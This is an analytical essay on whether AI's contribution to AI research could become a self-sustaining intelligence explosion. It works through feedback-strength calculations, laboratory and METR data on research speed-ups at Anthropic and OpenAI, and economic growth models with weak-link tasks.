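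Training data could also limit progress, because paying experts and collecting human work no longer help much once AI is better than the experts. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* argues that AI would then have to produce data better than any that now exists, which would slow an explosion without stopping it. Reinforcement learning can already produce data of this quality. The argument is strongest for mathematics and code, where a computer can check the answer. Ord warns that performance may level off without such a check, even with unlimited computing power.

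A distant ceiling is hard to detect in advance. In the standard S-shaped curve, growth is only 10 percent slower at a tenth of the ceiling than it would be without one. If the ceiling were a million times the starting level, a model with no ceiling would work well until AI had improved about 100,000-fold.

Ord combines a shortest possible round with a ceiling to sketch how an explosion might unfold:

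1. People do the research, and progress is exponential at a human pace.
2. AI takes over more of the work and rounds get shorter, so growth is faster than exponential.
3. Rounds reach their minimum length, and progress is exponential again, at a much higher machine pace.
4. AI approaches the ceiling, and progress levels off.

The middle column of the first table follows the first three steps. If the ceiling in that example were only eight times the starting level, progress would stop before reaching the steady machine pace, so the order depends on how far away each limit is.

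Rising difficulty can end an acceleration gradually, as it does in Burtsev's model. The model uses a scale on which 0.5 stands for human-level AI, 0.8 for AI well beyond it, and 1 for the limit of current methods. Burtsev sets the delay at half a year and varies only the recursive gain. With no feedback, the model reaches 0.5 in 24 years, a figure Burtsev chose to match expert surveys.

| Recursive gain | Range in which gains reinforce one another | Years to 0.5 | Years to 0.8 |
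|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 24.0 | 96.0 |
| 0.5 | none | 21.4 | 74.1 |
| 3 | about 0.1 to 0.3 | 12.9 | 24.7 |
| 6 | 0 to 0.67 | 8.4 | 11.1 |
| 15 | 0 to 0.87 | 4.5 | 4.95 |

At a gain of 3, the self-reinforcing period ends well before human-level AI, but it still nearly halves the time to 0.5 and cuts the time to 0.8 by about three quarters. Even feedback that never passes the threshold brings the later stage forward by 22 years. The effect on the later stage is larger because the gains have longer to accumulate. Nobody has measured the recursive gain, so we cannot yet tell which row is closest to reality.

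### Years of progress in one year

A model with an upper limit can be used to estimate how much progress an acceleration would deliver before it ended. Davidson and Houlden simulate a company where AI has replaced all the researchers and the stock of chips stays fixed. The outcome depends on how much automation speeds up software progress at first, how far software can improve before it reaches its limits, and r, which falls as software nears those limits.

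They estimate about a 60 percent chance that more than three years of AI progress would happen in less than one year, and about a 20 percent chance that more than ten years would. A year of progress here means a year at the recent pace, and they attribute about half of that progress to software and half to more computing. The simulation adds no chips, so all the progress has to come from software. To make three years of progress in one, software would have to improve at about six times its recent pace on average. Ten years of progress would require about 20 times.

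Fitting three years of progress into one wouldn't require progress to keep accelerating. If r is exactly one, the pace stays at the level automation first brings it to, so a lasting sixfold increase would be enough. Fitting ten years into one would be much harder. If every training run took 100 days, fewer than four rounds would fit into the year, and each new model would have to add about 2.7 years of progress.

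The distance to the limits is the weakest part of the simulation. Davidson and Houlden estimated it partly by asking people how much more efficient than the human brain AI might become. In a reply to comments, one of them agreed it was fair to argue that the range should be much wider, with more probability on very dramatic explosions. Ord is more sceptical and thinks AI research on AI probably won't set off an explosion, according to a summary of an interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin recorded in July 2026.

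### The same progress on different scales

All of these forecasts also depend on the scale for measuring AI. In chess, for example, Ord points out that the usual rating, Elo, is the logarithm of a player's strength, where strength determines the odds of winning. A program that gains 100 Elo points every year improves linearly on the rating scale, but its odds against a fixed opponent grow exponentially, multiplying by about 1.8 each year. Both descriptions are correct, so a claim that AI progress is linear or exponential means little until one knows the scale.

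Taking logarithms can also remove an acceleration. The measure e^(0.05t²) grows faster than exponentially, but its logarithm, 0.05t², grows slower than exponentially. A singularity remains after this change, because if a quantity goes to infinity at some date, its logarithm does too. Acceleration therefore depends more on the scale than a singularity does, and acceleration is what analysts can hope to observe.

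Doubling algorithmic efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, which is a good reason to measure efficiency on an ordinary scale rather than a logarithmic one. Capability has no such natural unit, but the feedback condition from Cunningham and colleagues does not depend on the scale used. If a different scale makes capability rise twice as fast in percentage terms, each one percent increase in capability adds half as much to research, so the product of the two elasticities stays the same. An analyst can therefore use any sensible measure of capability, as long as both elasticities are calculated with the same one.

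Some scales can even reach infinity without anything extraordinary happening. If an AI system goes from 90 to 99 to 99.9 percent reliability on a set of tasks, the average number of tasks per failure rises from 10 to 100 to 1,000. At 100 percent, that number is infinite, although the system has only stopped making mistakes on those tasks. Ord thinks METR's time horizons behave somewhat like this. A system with an infinite horizon would be perfectly reliable at the kinds of computer work METR tests, but it could still lack creativity or learn slowly from new experience. Ord therefore thinks time horizons are probably the wrong measure for detecting a singularity.

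## Measuring how strong the feedback is now

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues put current data into their condition for a self-sustaining acceleration. Call the product of its three terms q, so that the condition is

$$q = r \times \varepsilon_{R,C} \times \varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

They concluded that the feedback is still too weak to sustain itself, though it seems to be getting stronger. That conclusion relies on a single survey figure for how much AI helps researchers and assumes that r is exactly one.

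### What one index point has to be worth

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. In a regression across models, the index rises by about 4.5 points each time training compute doubles. If halving the compute a model needs is worth as much as doubling the compute available, then doubling algorithmic efficiency also adds about 4.5 points. With capability C defined as e^ECI, this makes ε_{C,A} about 6.5.

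At r = 1, q exceeds one if ε_{R,C} is above 1/6.5, or about 0.15. Gaining one index point takes about 15 percent more efficiency, which at r = 1 makes the next improvement about 15 percent harder to find. For q to exceed one, each extra point therefore has to raise research effort by at least 15 percent.

To estimate what a point has added so far, Cunningham and colleagues start with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent. Estimates of AI's help to engineers at that time were not clearly above zero. Claude Opus 4.8, from May 2026, scores 16 points higher. For the end point they take a fourfold speed-up, which Anthropic's staff reported in a survey about Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The average gain per point is then

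$$\frac{\ln 4}{16} \approx 0.087$$

or about 9 percent, which makes q about 0.56. To reach the threshold, research effort would have had to rise about 12-fold over the 16 points instead of fourfold.

The table keeps the 9 percent and varies r.

| r | Extra research effort needed per index point | q at 9 percent per point |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 31% | 0.28 |
| 0.83 | 18.5% | 0.47 |
| 1 | 15% | 0.56 |
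| 1.89 | 8% | 1.06 |

The conclusion changes at an r of about 1.8, which is within the defensible range of 0.5 to 2. So even someone who accepted the survey figure could conclude that the feedback is above or below the threshold.

Cunningham and colleagues consider the 6.5 the best-measured of the three terms. A rough check supports it for recent years. If efficiency triples and training compute grows four- or fivefold each year, the index should rise by 16 to 18 points a year. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. The fit is much worse for models without reasoning, which improved by only 6 points a year. If, as Gundlach and colleagues found, many algorithmic gains appear only in larger training runs, the 6.5 would also be too high for a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips, and each point would have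 to add more than 15 percent.

### Why a fourfold speed-up is not four times the research

In the survey, staff estimated how much faster they work with AI, but the condition depends on the rise in total research effort, which also includes computing for experiments. If labour has a weight of one third in research effort, quadrupling the productivity of all labour multiplies the total by 4^(1/3), or about 1.6. With this weight, the gain per index point falls from 9 percent to 3 percent, and q falls to 0.19.

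Even the rise in labour may be smaller than fourfold. Suppose a researcher spends half the week coding and AI makes the coding four times as fast. The same work then takes 62.5 percent of a week, so output rises 1.6-fold if the mix of work stays the same. But researchers can shift their time toward whatever AI does well, and agents can work overnight on tasks nobody would otherwise have attempted. Asking people how much faster they work could miss much of this extra output.

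People are also poor judges of their own speed-up. In early 2025, METR ran a trial in which 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well. METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, yet the developers afterwards believed that AI had cut their time by 20 percent, so they overstated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. The slowdown can't be assumed to apply to the agents of late 2026, which are far more capable, but the misjudgement is still relevant. If Anthropic's staff overstated their speed by the same factor, the true speed-up was about 2.7, and the average gain per point was about 6 percent even before any allowance for computing.

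METR's 2026 survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, well below Anthropic's fourfold figure. Not all the respondents worked at leading laboratories, so both figures could be right. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR criticized the sample size and the framing and coarseness of the questions, and noted that calibrated answers are hard to get.

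Counting lines of code doesn't solve the measurement problem. Anthropic reports that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

### The average and the next point

These corrections all lower the estimate, but one reason to raise it is that the 9 percent is an average over 15 months, whereas the threshold depends on what the next point adds. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge this and expect ε_{R,C} to be rising, noting that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

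Two of Anthropic's surveys suggest how large the difference might be. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that in February 2026 the median researcher claimed a twofold speed-up from Claude Opus 4.6. That model scored 13.2 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the first doubling was about 5 percent per point. If we use Opus 4.8's score, as Cunningham and colleagues do, the second doubling, from twofold to fourfold, took only 2.8 more points. That is 25 percent per point, well above the threshold.

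This figure is fragile because the two surveys used different averages, a median in February and a geometric mean in April, and because the fourfold speed-up was for Mythos Preview, not Opus 4.8. If Mythos Preview was more than 4.5 points better than Opus 4.6, the second doubling also falls below 15 percent per point. If labour is one third of research effort, the 25 percent falls to 8 percent, which is too little at r = 1 and just about enough at r = 1.89. Todd thinks the reported speed-ups are growing rapidly but doubts their absolute size.

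The gain per point could also fall. AI agents left to optimize an algorithm often hit diminishing returns quickly, which Cunningham and colleagues count as evidence against acceleration.

### How much of the work AI does

Laboratories have begun to publish more direct data. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a measure of the share of AI research and development that AI performs. By this measure, Claude led 26 percent of the work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. People supervised the work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who had led it.

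The increase is remarkable, but the share of work AI does is not a measure of how much it speeds up research. Suppose AI did 26 percent of the tasks at no cost and gave no help with the rest. If the laboratory needs all tasks in fixed proportions, its staff could get at most 35 percent more done. If tasks can partly replace one another, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, the maximum is about 83 percent. Any larger gain has to come from AI's help with the 74 percent of the work that people still lead, which this measure does not count.

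OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) measures how long agents run. Until June, agents in the research organization ran for less total time than its staff worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday. Running time includes failed attempts and idle loops, so it doesn't measure useful labour. Experiments per active experimenter also reached their highest level since tracking began in January 2025, but OpenAI points out that its computing power grew a great deal over the same period. High-level planning remained a minimal part of the work researchers gave to agents.

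OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report, published in November 2026, found that agents completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help in October, up from 23 percent in March. Success rates varied widely by type of task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75 percent of those that involved writing complex code for running models.

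Success rates are better evidence than lines of code because they concern real research tasks with a checkable result, but they don't measure how much faster research goes. Researchers probably hand over harder tasks as agents improve, so the rise from 23 to 46 percent may understate the progress. For the September report, OpenAI had an AI classifier judge the outcomes and left out the uncertain ones. It also found that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention.

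Spending on AI labour could be more informative than any of these, because it reflects what the laboratory thinks the labour is worth. Cunningham and colleagues suppose that an extra index point is worth as much as γ percent more inference compute for every one percent rise in C. Older estimates imply a γ of 0.15 to 0.3. If the laboratory spends its budget efficiently, then

$$\varepsilon_{R,C} = \gamma\, S_K$$

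where S_K is the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers. At r = 1 and γ = 0.3, q exceeds one only if S_K is above 51 percent. At γ = 0.15, even a laboratory that spent its whole research budget on AI labour would fall just short. With a share of 10 percent and the higher γ, q would be about 0.2.

No laboratory publishes S_K, but it is clearly rising. OpenAI reported that internal coding's share of its research computing rose a hundredfold in six months, so that share must have started below 1 percent. The median OpenAI researcher's use of agents rose from about $600 a day in mid-August to $2,400 in October, at the prices outside customers pay. Those prices overstate OpenAI's own costs, and part of the rise may come from a switch to more expensive models.

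### Has progress sped up?

If feedback is getting stronger, AI should be improving faster. It did speed up in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that growth in the index accelerated by 90 percent in April and growth in METR's time horizons by 40 percent in October. Both changes roughly coincide with the arrival of reasoning models. Agents could do little research at the time, so this acceleration is poor evidence of feedback.

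The best score from any laboratory has since risen in almost a straight line, by about 15 points a year both from September 2024 to August 2025 and from then to June 2026. Because the index rises with the logarithm of efficiency and computing, a straight line means steady exponential growth in the two together.

Anthropic's models are an exception. From Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, the company's best public model gained about 13 points a year. From then to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it gained about 22 points a year, 1.7 times as fast. If the earlier period starts with Claude 3.7 Sonnet instead, the ratio is 2.6. Nine months of data and a handful of models are too little to estimate the ratio more precisely.

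METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined the same change with internal data. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks reviewing training compute, staffing, employee surveys and the performance of released and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speedup, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

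EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports a central figure of 1.9 for the acceleration in Anthropic's benchmark progress. The figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and METR acknowledges that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders therefore can't check the 80 percent figure, which matters most for the feedback.

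A good rival explanation is that Anthropic's pace increased because it benefited late from large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), points out that the 2024 acceleration in the industry's best score was an acceleration at OpenAI. Anthropic's pace didn't change then, but roughly doubled about a year later, so each laboratory has sped up once, by a similar factor. METR's finding that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025 fits this explanation.

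Larger models could explain another part. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that a single jump with the Mythos models, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before, also matched the data well. METR had argued against a jump alone, but not against this combination.

More time would help separate these explanations, because a new training method should produce one break and then a straight line, while self-sustaining feedback should produce a curve that keeps getting steeper. Epoch AI has compared both shapes, along with several others. OpenAI is another test, because its researchers also rely heavily on agents. Its public models improved only slightly faster between August 2025 and April 2026 than in the year before. But OpenAI's use of agents grew most after June, so the effect on its models may not have appeared yet.

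### What a doubling would imply

If METR is right that the pace of progress has doubled, mainly because of AI, then researchers must be working far more than twice as fast, Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. (Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.) Progress comes from algorithms and training compute. If each contributes half and the compute contribution stays the same, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra uses a factor of two to three. If labour and experimental compute have equal weight in algorithm research, labour has to rise by the square of that factor, which is four to nine. Ideas also run out faster at the higher pace, which brings Cotra's estimate of the current speed-up to about tenfold, with wide uncertainty.

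Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12-fold, which Cotra finds a surprisingly good match for the calculation. The match is weaker than it looks because the calculation depends heavily on the weight given to labour. With a weight of one third instead of one half, the range is 8 to 27 times before allowing for ideas becoming harder to find. A tenfold speed-up is also hard to reconcile with AI leading only 26 percent of the work in August, unless AI had also made the rest several times faster.

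A doubling doesn't imply that acceleration has become self-sustaining. If capability feeds back with strength q, the combined growth rate s of efficiency and training compute consists of the rate s₀ without AI's help plus a contribution of qs. Solving for s gives

$$s = \frac{s_0}{1-q}$$

The table applies this to METR's estimates, assuming that AI caused the whole change and that the new pace has become steady.

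| Progress compared with the earlier pace | Implied q |
|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 0.09 |
| 1.4 times | 0.29 |
| 1.9 times | 0.47 |
| 2.9 times | 0.66 |

Even the top of METR's range is compatible with feedback that would fade if staff and chips stopped growing. The central figure is close to the 0.56 from the survey calculation, though the two share some uncertainties. q is higher than the table shows if the pace is still rising, and lower if Anthropic got a temporary boost from adopting agents quickly.

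Cotra's naive extrapolation assumes the acceleration compounds and reaches superintelligence within a year, which requires q to keep rising past one. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) emphasizes that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But failing to see a bottleneck is weak evidence that none exists when each new tool shifts the work toward whatever AI does least well.

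Anthropic's safety policy uses a different threshold, which is met when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI plausibly caused the increase. In the model above, doubling the pace takes a q of only 0.5. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August the company didn't believe its research had reached double speed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

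### Naam's case that the loop is much too weak

Naam (2026) estimates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the feedback would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, which means a q of 0.1 to 0.2. The figures above give about the same range. A fourfold speed-up of labour over 16 index points, with labour at one third of research effort, gives 0.19, and a twofold speed-up gives 0.09.

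Naam expects AI to keep improving very fast by the standards of other technologies, but argues that large gains in code and completed tasks lead to much smaller gains in overall progress, and that keeping up even the present pace has taken exponentially more resources. As ideas get harder to find, laboratories may need better AI just to avoid slowing down. Cotra agrees that AI's help has to keep growing just to hold a faster pace, so they disagree about how quickly that help is growing.

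One reply is that Naam's range depends on r as much as the original calibration does. At r = 1.89, the same two speed-ups give q values of 0.35 and 0.18, so the loop would need to be about three to six times stronger. Another reply is that a range based on average gains will be too low if recent models have added much more per point than earlier ones.

METR's assessment, published six weeks after Naam's essay, is the most serious challenge to Naam's figure. A q of 0.1 to 0.2 would make progress only 11 to 25 percent faster in the long run. Whether that estimate holds depends largely on what caused Anthropic's speed-up. If AI assistance accounts for most of a doubling there, Naam's figure is too low, at least for that company. If nostalgebraist is right about reasoning training, or the true acceleration is near 1.1, the bottom of METR's range, the figure holds.

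The evidence so far suggests that q is probably below one, but any value from 0.1 to 0.6 is easy to defend. It is harder to judge how long q will stay below one. The share of work that Claude leads rose from almost nothing to a quarter in six months, so a feedback loop that is five times too weak to sustain itself today may not stay that weak for long. But Naam later found that OpenAI's task horizon on real work grew slowly from June to October. Naam also concedes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and "could well be next" among them.

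### What laboratories would have to publish

Outsiders can't narrow this range much without figures that only the laboratories have. The table is based mainly on requests by Cunningham and colleagues.

| Figure to publish | Term it would help to estimate | What outsiders have now |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of each model since 2024, including later stages of training | growth of efficiency, and so r | estimates from 1.5 to 10 times a year |
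| Research staff by role and seniority | growth of research effort, and so r | total head counts |
| Yearly research spending on staff, experiments, data and AI labour | r and S_K | rough estimates for experiments, none for AI labour |
| Efficiency gains measured at several model sizes | ε_{C,A} | a regression that assumes gains are equal at every size |
| Share of technical advances that AI produced | ε_{R,C} | Anthropic's share of work led by Claude |
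| Trials that compare research with older and newer models | ε_{R,C} | staff surveys |

Spending totals would be more useful if the laboratory made its own price index. Computing gets cheaper every year while wages don't, so no ordinary index can convert dollars into research effort.

The test in the last row would do the most to settle the argument. A laboratory could randomly assign research teams to use either the newest model or an older one, and give both groups the same computing power. Comparing models with similar capabilities would be a poor test. In Epoch AI's scores, Opus 4.8 is 1.8 points above Opus 4.7, so at r = 1 it would have to raise research effort by about 30 percent, an effect that ordinary differences between teams could easily hide. Opus 4.8 is 7.8 points above Opus 4.5, released six months earlier, so it would have to raise research effort 3.3-fold over that model.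 A modest trial could detect an effect of that size or rule it out.

Secrecy is the main obstacle to measuring the feedback. Anthropic told METR that its redactions removed information that could help other developers move faster. Growth rates and spending shares are most of the data needed to test the condition, and disclosing them would help competitors much less than describing research methods would. Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators access to internal data and have them monitor key metrics. OpenAI says the law should require companies to publicly track their progress toward self-improving AI.

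## Working out what it would mean for economic growth

If AI progress becomes self-sustaining, economic output might accelerate with it or might hardly respond. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) collects forecasts in which AI adds from 0.1 to 30 percentage points to annual growth over the next decade. Some forecasters who expect little extra growth also expect AI to improve very fast, so the disagreement is partly about how much of that improvement will reach the economy.

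### Narrow and broad capabilities

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capability, which speeds up algorithm research, from broad capability, which raises output elsewhere. They also work out when broad capability would accelerate too.

Write C_B for broad capability. It grows at the rate ε × g_A, where ε is the percentage rise in C_B from a one percent rise in algorithmic efficiency A. Even if g_A is rising, broad capability slows down if ε falls faster. It therefore accelerates only if

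$$\text{feedback strength} + \frac{d\ln \varepsilon}{d\ln A} > 1$$

Cunningham and colleagues call the second term a superelasticity. Suppose the feedback strength is 1.2 and ε falls by 0.3 percent for each one percent rise in A, so the sum is 0.9. After ten doublings of A, algorithms improve four times as fast as at the start, but each improvement adds an eighth as much to broad capability. Broad capability then grows at half its original rate, even though AI research is well above its threshold. Whether output accelerates also depends on another superelasticity, for the step from broad capability to output.

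A lack of data for messier practical work could make the superelasticity negative. Cunningham and colleagues find it plausible that AI would pull ahead in algorithm research first, because computers already beat people at many well-defined optimization problems. They admit that the clean division is a simplification. Much of programming and mathematics is easy to check, so even a narrow acceleration would affect the economy, though very unevenly. Their evidence on AI capabilities in general points to a superelasticity near zero, but it comes from benchmarks, which mostly test work with checkable answers.

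A narrow acceleration could fund itself for a while, because a laboratory whose revenue grows can buy more chips. This loop already operates without any visible change in GDP.

### When one sector becomes free

Broadly capable AI might still raise output slowly if some necessary work stays hard to automate. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) describes an economy in which every task is essential and the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is below one. The paper calls these tasks weak links because the scarcest ones limit everything else.

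Suppose a sector that accounts for 5 percent of all costs becomes free, and everyone can have as much of its product as they like. At σ = 0.5, the equation works like a job made up of steps. If the job takes 100 minutes and one step takes five of them, making that step instant leaves 95 minutes, so a worker completes 5.3 percent more jobs. For a sector with cost share s, the general formula is

$$\frac{Y_{\text{new}}}{Y_{\text{old}}} = \left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$$

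This formula holds the output of all other tasks fixed. If the sector's workers and equipment move to those tasks and are equally productive there, the exponent becomes 1/(1 − σ) and the gain is larger.

| σ | Rise in output, other tasks unchanged | Rise in output if workers and equipment move |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.2% | 7.6% |
| 0.5 | 5.3% | 10.8% |
| 0.75 | 16.6% | 22.8% |
| 0.9 | 59% | 67% |
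| 1 | no limit | no limit |

These are one-off gains. With σ between 0.3 and 0.5, if the sector took ten years to become free, growth would be 0.2 to 1 percentage point higher in those years and then return to its earlier rate. The last row helps explain why Davidson and colleagues, who set σ to one, need only 13 percent of tasks automated for explosive growth.

Jones and Tonetti apply the formula to software, which is about 2 percent of American GDP. Unlimited free software would raise output by about 2 percent at σ = 0.5. They then suppose that AI does all cognitive work, which they take to be a third of GDP, with unlimited productivity. At σ = 0.3, output rises by 19 percent (their draft rounds it to 18). Labour earns about two thirds of GDP, so another third goes to the remaining human work. If everyone AI replaced moved into that work and were as productive as the people already doing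 it, with no new machines, the same equation would give a gain of about 48 percent. The 19 percent figure therefore depends a good deal on former office workers being unable to retrain as electricians or nurses.

### Weak links in the past and the future

To find out how automation has affected growth, Jones and Tonetti asked an OpenAI research model to list the essential tasks in several industries and estimate what share of them machines did in each decade. In American private business, that share rose from about a third in 1950 to 81 percent in 2023, with machines taking over about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year. Machines also got better at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did, so the economy gained as work moved from people to machines. If no more tasks had been automated after 1950, at least 87 percent of the productivity growth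 since then would not have happened.

These figures are preliminary. *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), Markus' Academy's summary of a talk Jones and Tonetti gave about six weeks before this draft, puts automation's share of past growth at around half. The results depend heavily on their measurement of automation, which they call "heroic". If the AI model overstated the pace of automation by a factor of two, the machines' estimated lead would shrink from 3.6 points to 0.1.

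They then simulate the future with a loop in which automation produces ideas and ideas allow more automation. Goods and research use the same tasks, σ is 0.3, and r is one third. In the first simulation, machines keep improving as they have across private business. Growth rises from 2 percent to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 percent higher than without the acceleration.

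In the second simulation, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth starts at 4.2 percent, passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

Jones and Tonetti also calculate the strength of the whole loop, and growth eventually explodes if it exceeds one. It is 2.06 in the second simulation and 0.95 in the first, so even the slow economy is only just below the threshold. With population growing by 1 percent a year, the slow economy's growth rate would eventually rise to 19 percent. If σ were 0.5 instead of 0.3, their approximate formula would put the strength at 1.3, which is above the threshold, so the model is a poor guide to whether growth eventually explodes.

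The model is a better guide to the next few decades than to the long run, because its slow start does not depend on how much work is eventually left for people. Jones and Tonetti compare an economy where 3 percent of tasks always need people, one where machines eventually do everything, and one where the human share shrinks forever without reaching zero. In the first simulation, all three grow at nearly the same rate for 75 years. They diverge only when growth comes to depend mainly on the last human tasks. If 5 percent of tasks stayed human forever and everything else became free, output would end up about 3.6 times as high at σ = 0.3. Growth would then fall to the rate at which people get better at their tasks, 0.5 percent a year in the model.

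Charles Jones, whose 1995 equation underlies most of these models, reviews the wider question in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026). American income per person has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years, through electrification, the internal combustion engine and the internet. Jones points out that a desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times as productive, because the user still has to decide which calculation to run.

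Jones's published overview puts the likely future between business as usual, with growth at 2 percent, and rapid acceleration. Growth could perhaps exceed 5 percent a year if AI eventually removes nearly all the weak links. Jones also warns that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may bring its harms forward, since an attacker needs to break only one link. In a May 2026 talk with the same title, he presented newer simulations in which growth with computer-like progress everywhere reaches 13 percent by 2040, up from just under 10 in the March draft. A note in the Chinese translation, *AI与我们的经济未来* (2026), discloses that Anthropic approached Jones once the article was in proofs, and that he would work there as a paid employee from 30 June 2026.

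### Delays outside the laboratory

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) think an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening. They still consider growth above 10 percent "extremely unlikely" in the next 10 to 15 years, and regard 4 to 5 percent, more than twice the usual rate, as a more reasonable baseline. They stress that these numbers are very uncertain and not a forecast.

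One suggested approach is to start with how much richer people will be in 15 years. Becoming twice as rich requires growth of 4.7 percent a year, and becoming ten times as rich requires 16.6 percent. Another 15 years at the higher rate would make people a hundred times as rich as today. This is a useful check on careless forecasts, but intuition about how rich people will be is not strong evidence. In 1870, few Americans would have expected their descendants to be nearly twenty times as rich, which is what growth of 2 percent a year produced.

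Moll and Imas accept that a textbook model can generate explosive growth once machines replace labour. Their objection is that such models need five things to happen together:

1. Automation spreads quickly through the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on what AI automates.
3. The output finds buyers, and firms invest to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much economic value.
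5. Automated research makes technology itself improve explosively.

The second is the least obvious. If productivity doubles every year in the sector with a 5 percent cost share, with σ = 0.5 and workers free to move, the sector raises total output by about 3 percent in the first year but only 0.5 percent in the sixth. The price of its output falls much faster than the quantity sold grows, so people spend a shrinking share of their income on it. They spend more on things that remain scarce, such as land, energy and what Imas calls the relational sector. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Imas defines this as goods and services whose value depends partly on human involvement.

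History supports the first concern. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* notes that the first commercial power station opened in 1882, but electricity didn't overtake steam as a source of power in American industry until 1920. Computers also took decades to spread. Medical AI has to satisfy device regulators, and hospitals need to know who pays if it misses a tumour. New chip factories take years to build. AI could shorten some of these delays by handling paperwork or helping with design, but legislatures would still have to decide who is liable.

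The claim that all five conditions have to hold is too strong, at least for a short burst of growth. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from Anthropic's research institute, models three scenarios up to 2030. In the most extreme, AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, and GDP is 32 percent higher than it would be without AI. Almost all of that gain comes after 2027, so growth reaches 15 percent a year. Faster research raises labour productivity by less than 1 percent in this scenario, so double-digit growth doesn't require the fifth condition.

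The model uses a σ of 0.5, so weak links don't rule out such a burst either. A large one-off gain produces very fast growth if it arrives within three years. Korinek and colleagues don't estimate the scenario's probability, and they leave out robotics. Their model also can't produce a singularity, so it doesn't show whether growth would stay at 15 percent after 2030.

### The case for explosive growth

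Erdil and Besiroglu argue that standard models predict explosive growth by default once AI can replace human workers. In their account, output funds more AI workers, who produce more output, so growth could explode without a self-sustaining acceleration in AI research. Software progress could also accelerate without much growth in output.

They also examine the objections and find that many never put a number on the limit. Showing that land, energy or physical laws would hold growth below 30 percent a year is harder than saying they will slow it. Regulation is a more serious obstacle, but to prevent explosive growth, many countries would have to coordinate for a long time while AI became cheaper to train and the rewards for defecting grew.

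The supply of workers could expand fast enough. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI*, a summary of the same review, assumes that computing costs no less than it does today and that an AI worker needs about as much computing as a human brain. The effective workforce would then grow by double-digit percentages each year, because most of any extra income would be spent on cheap AI workers. Nobody knows how much computing such workers would need.

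*GATE* (2025) models the links between investment in chips, research on hardware and software, and the automation of work. It accounts for part of the objection from delay by making it more expensive to expand computing or other capital quickly. Potlogea and Ho report that growth in the model still surges more easily than expected. However, the added costs reflect only the difficulty of building capacity quickly, which is one of the obstacles that Moll and Imas describe.

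The best reply to the weak-link argument is that AI able to do nearly all work would remove the weak links. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor argues that σ stops mattering much once the scarcest tasks no longer need people, and expects general-purpose robots to match a typical worker around 2030 and growth of at least 30 percent by 2040. *Discussion* (Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian, 2026) summarizes work by the economist Pascual Restrepo in which, once AI can do all economically important work, economic growth depends on growth in computing rather than on human labour.

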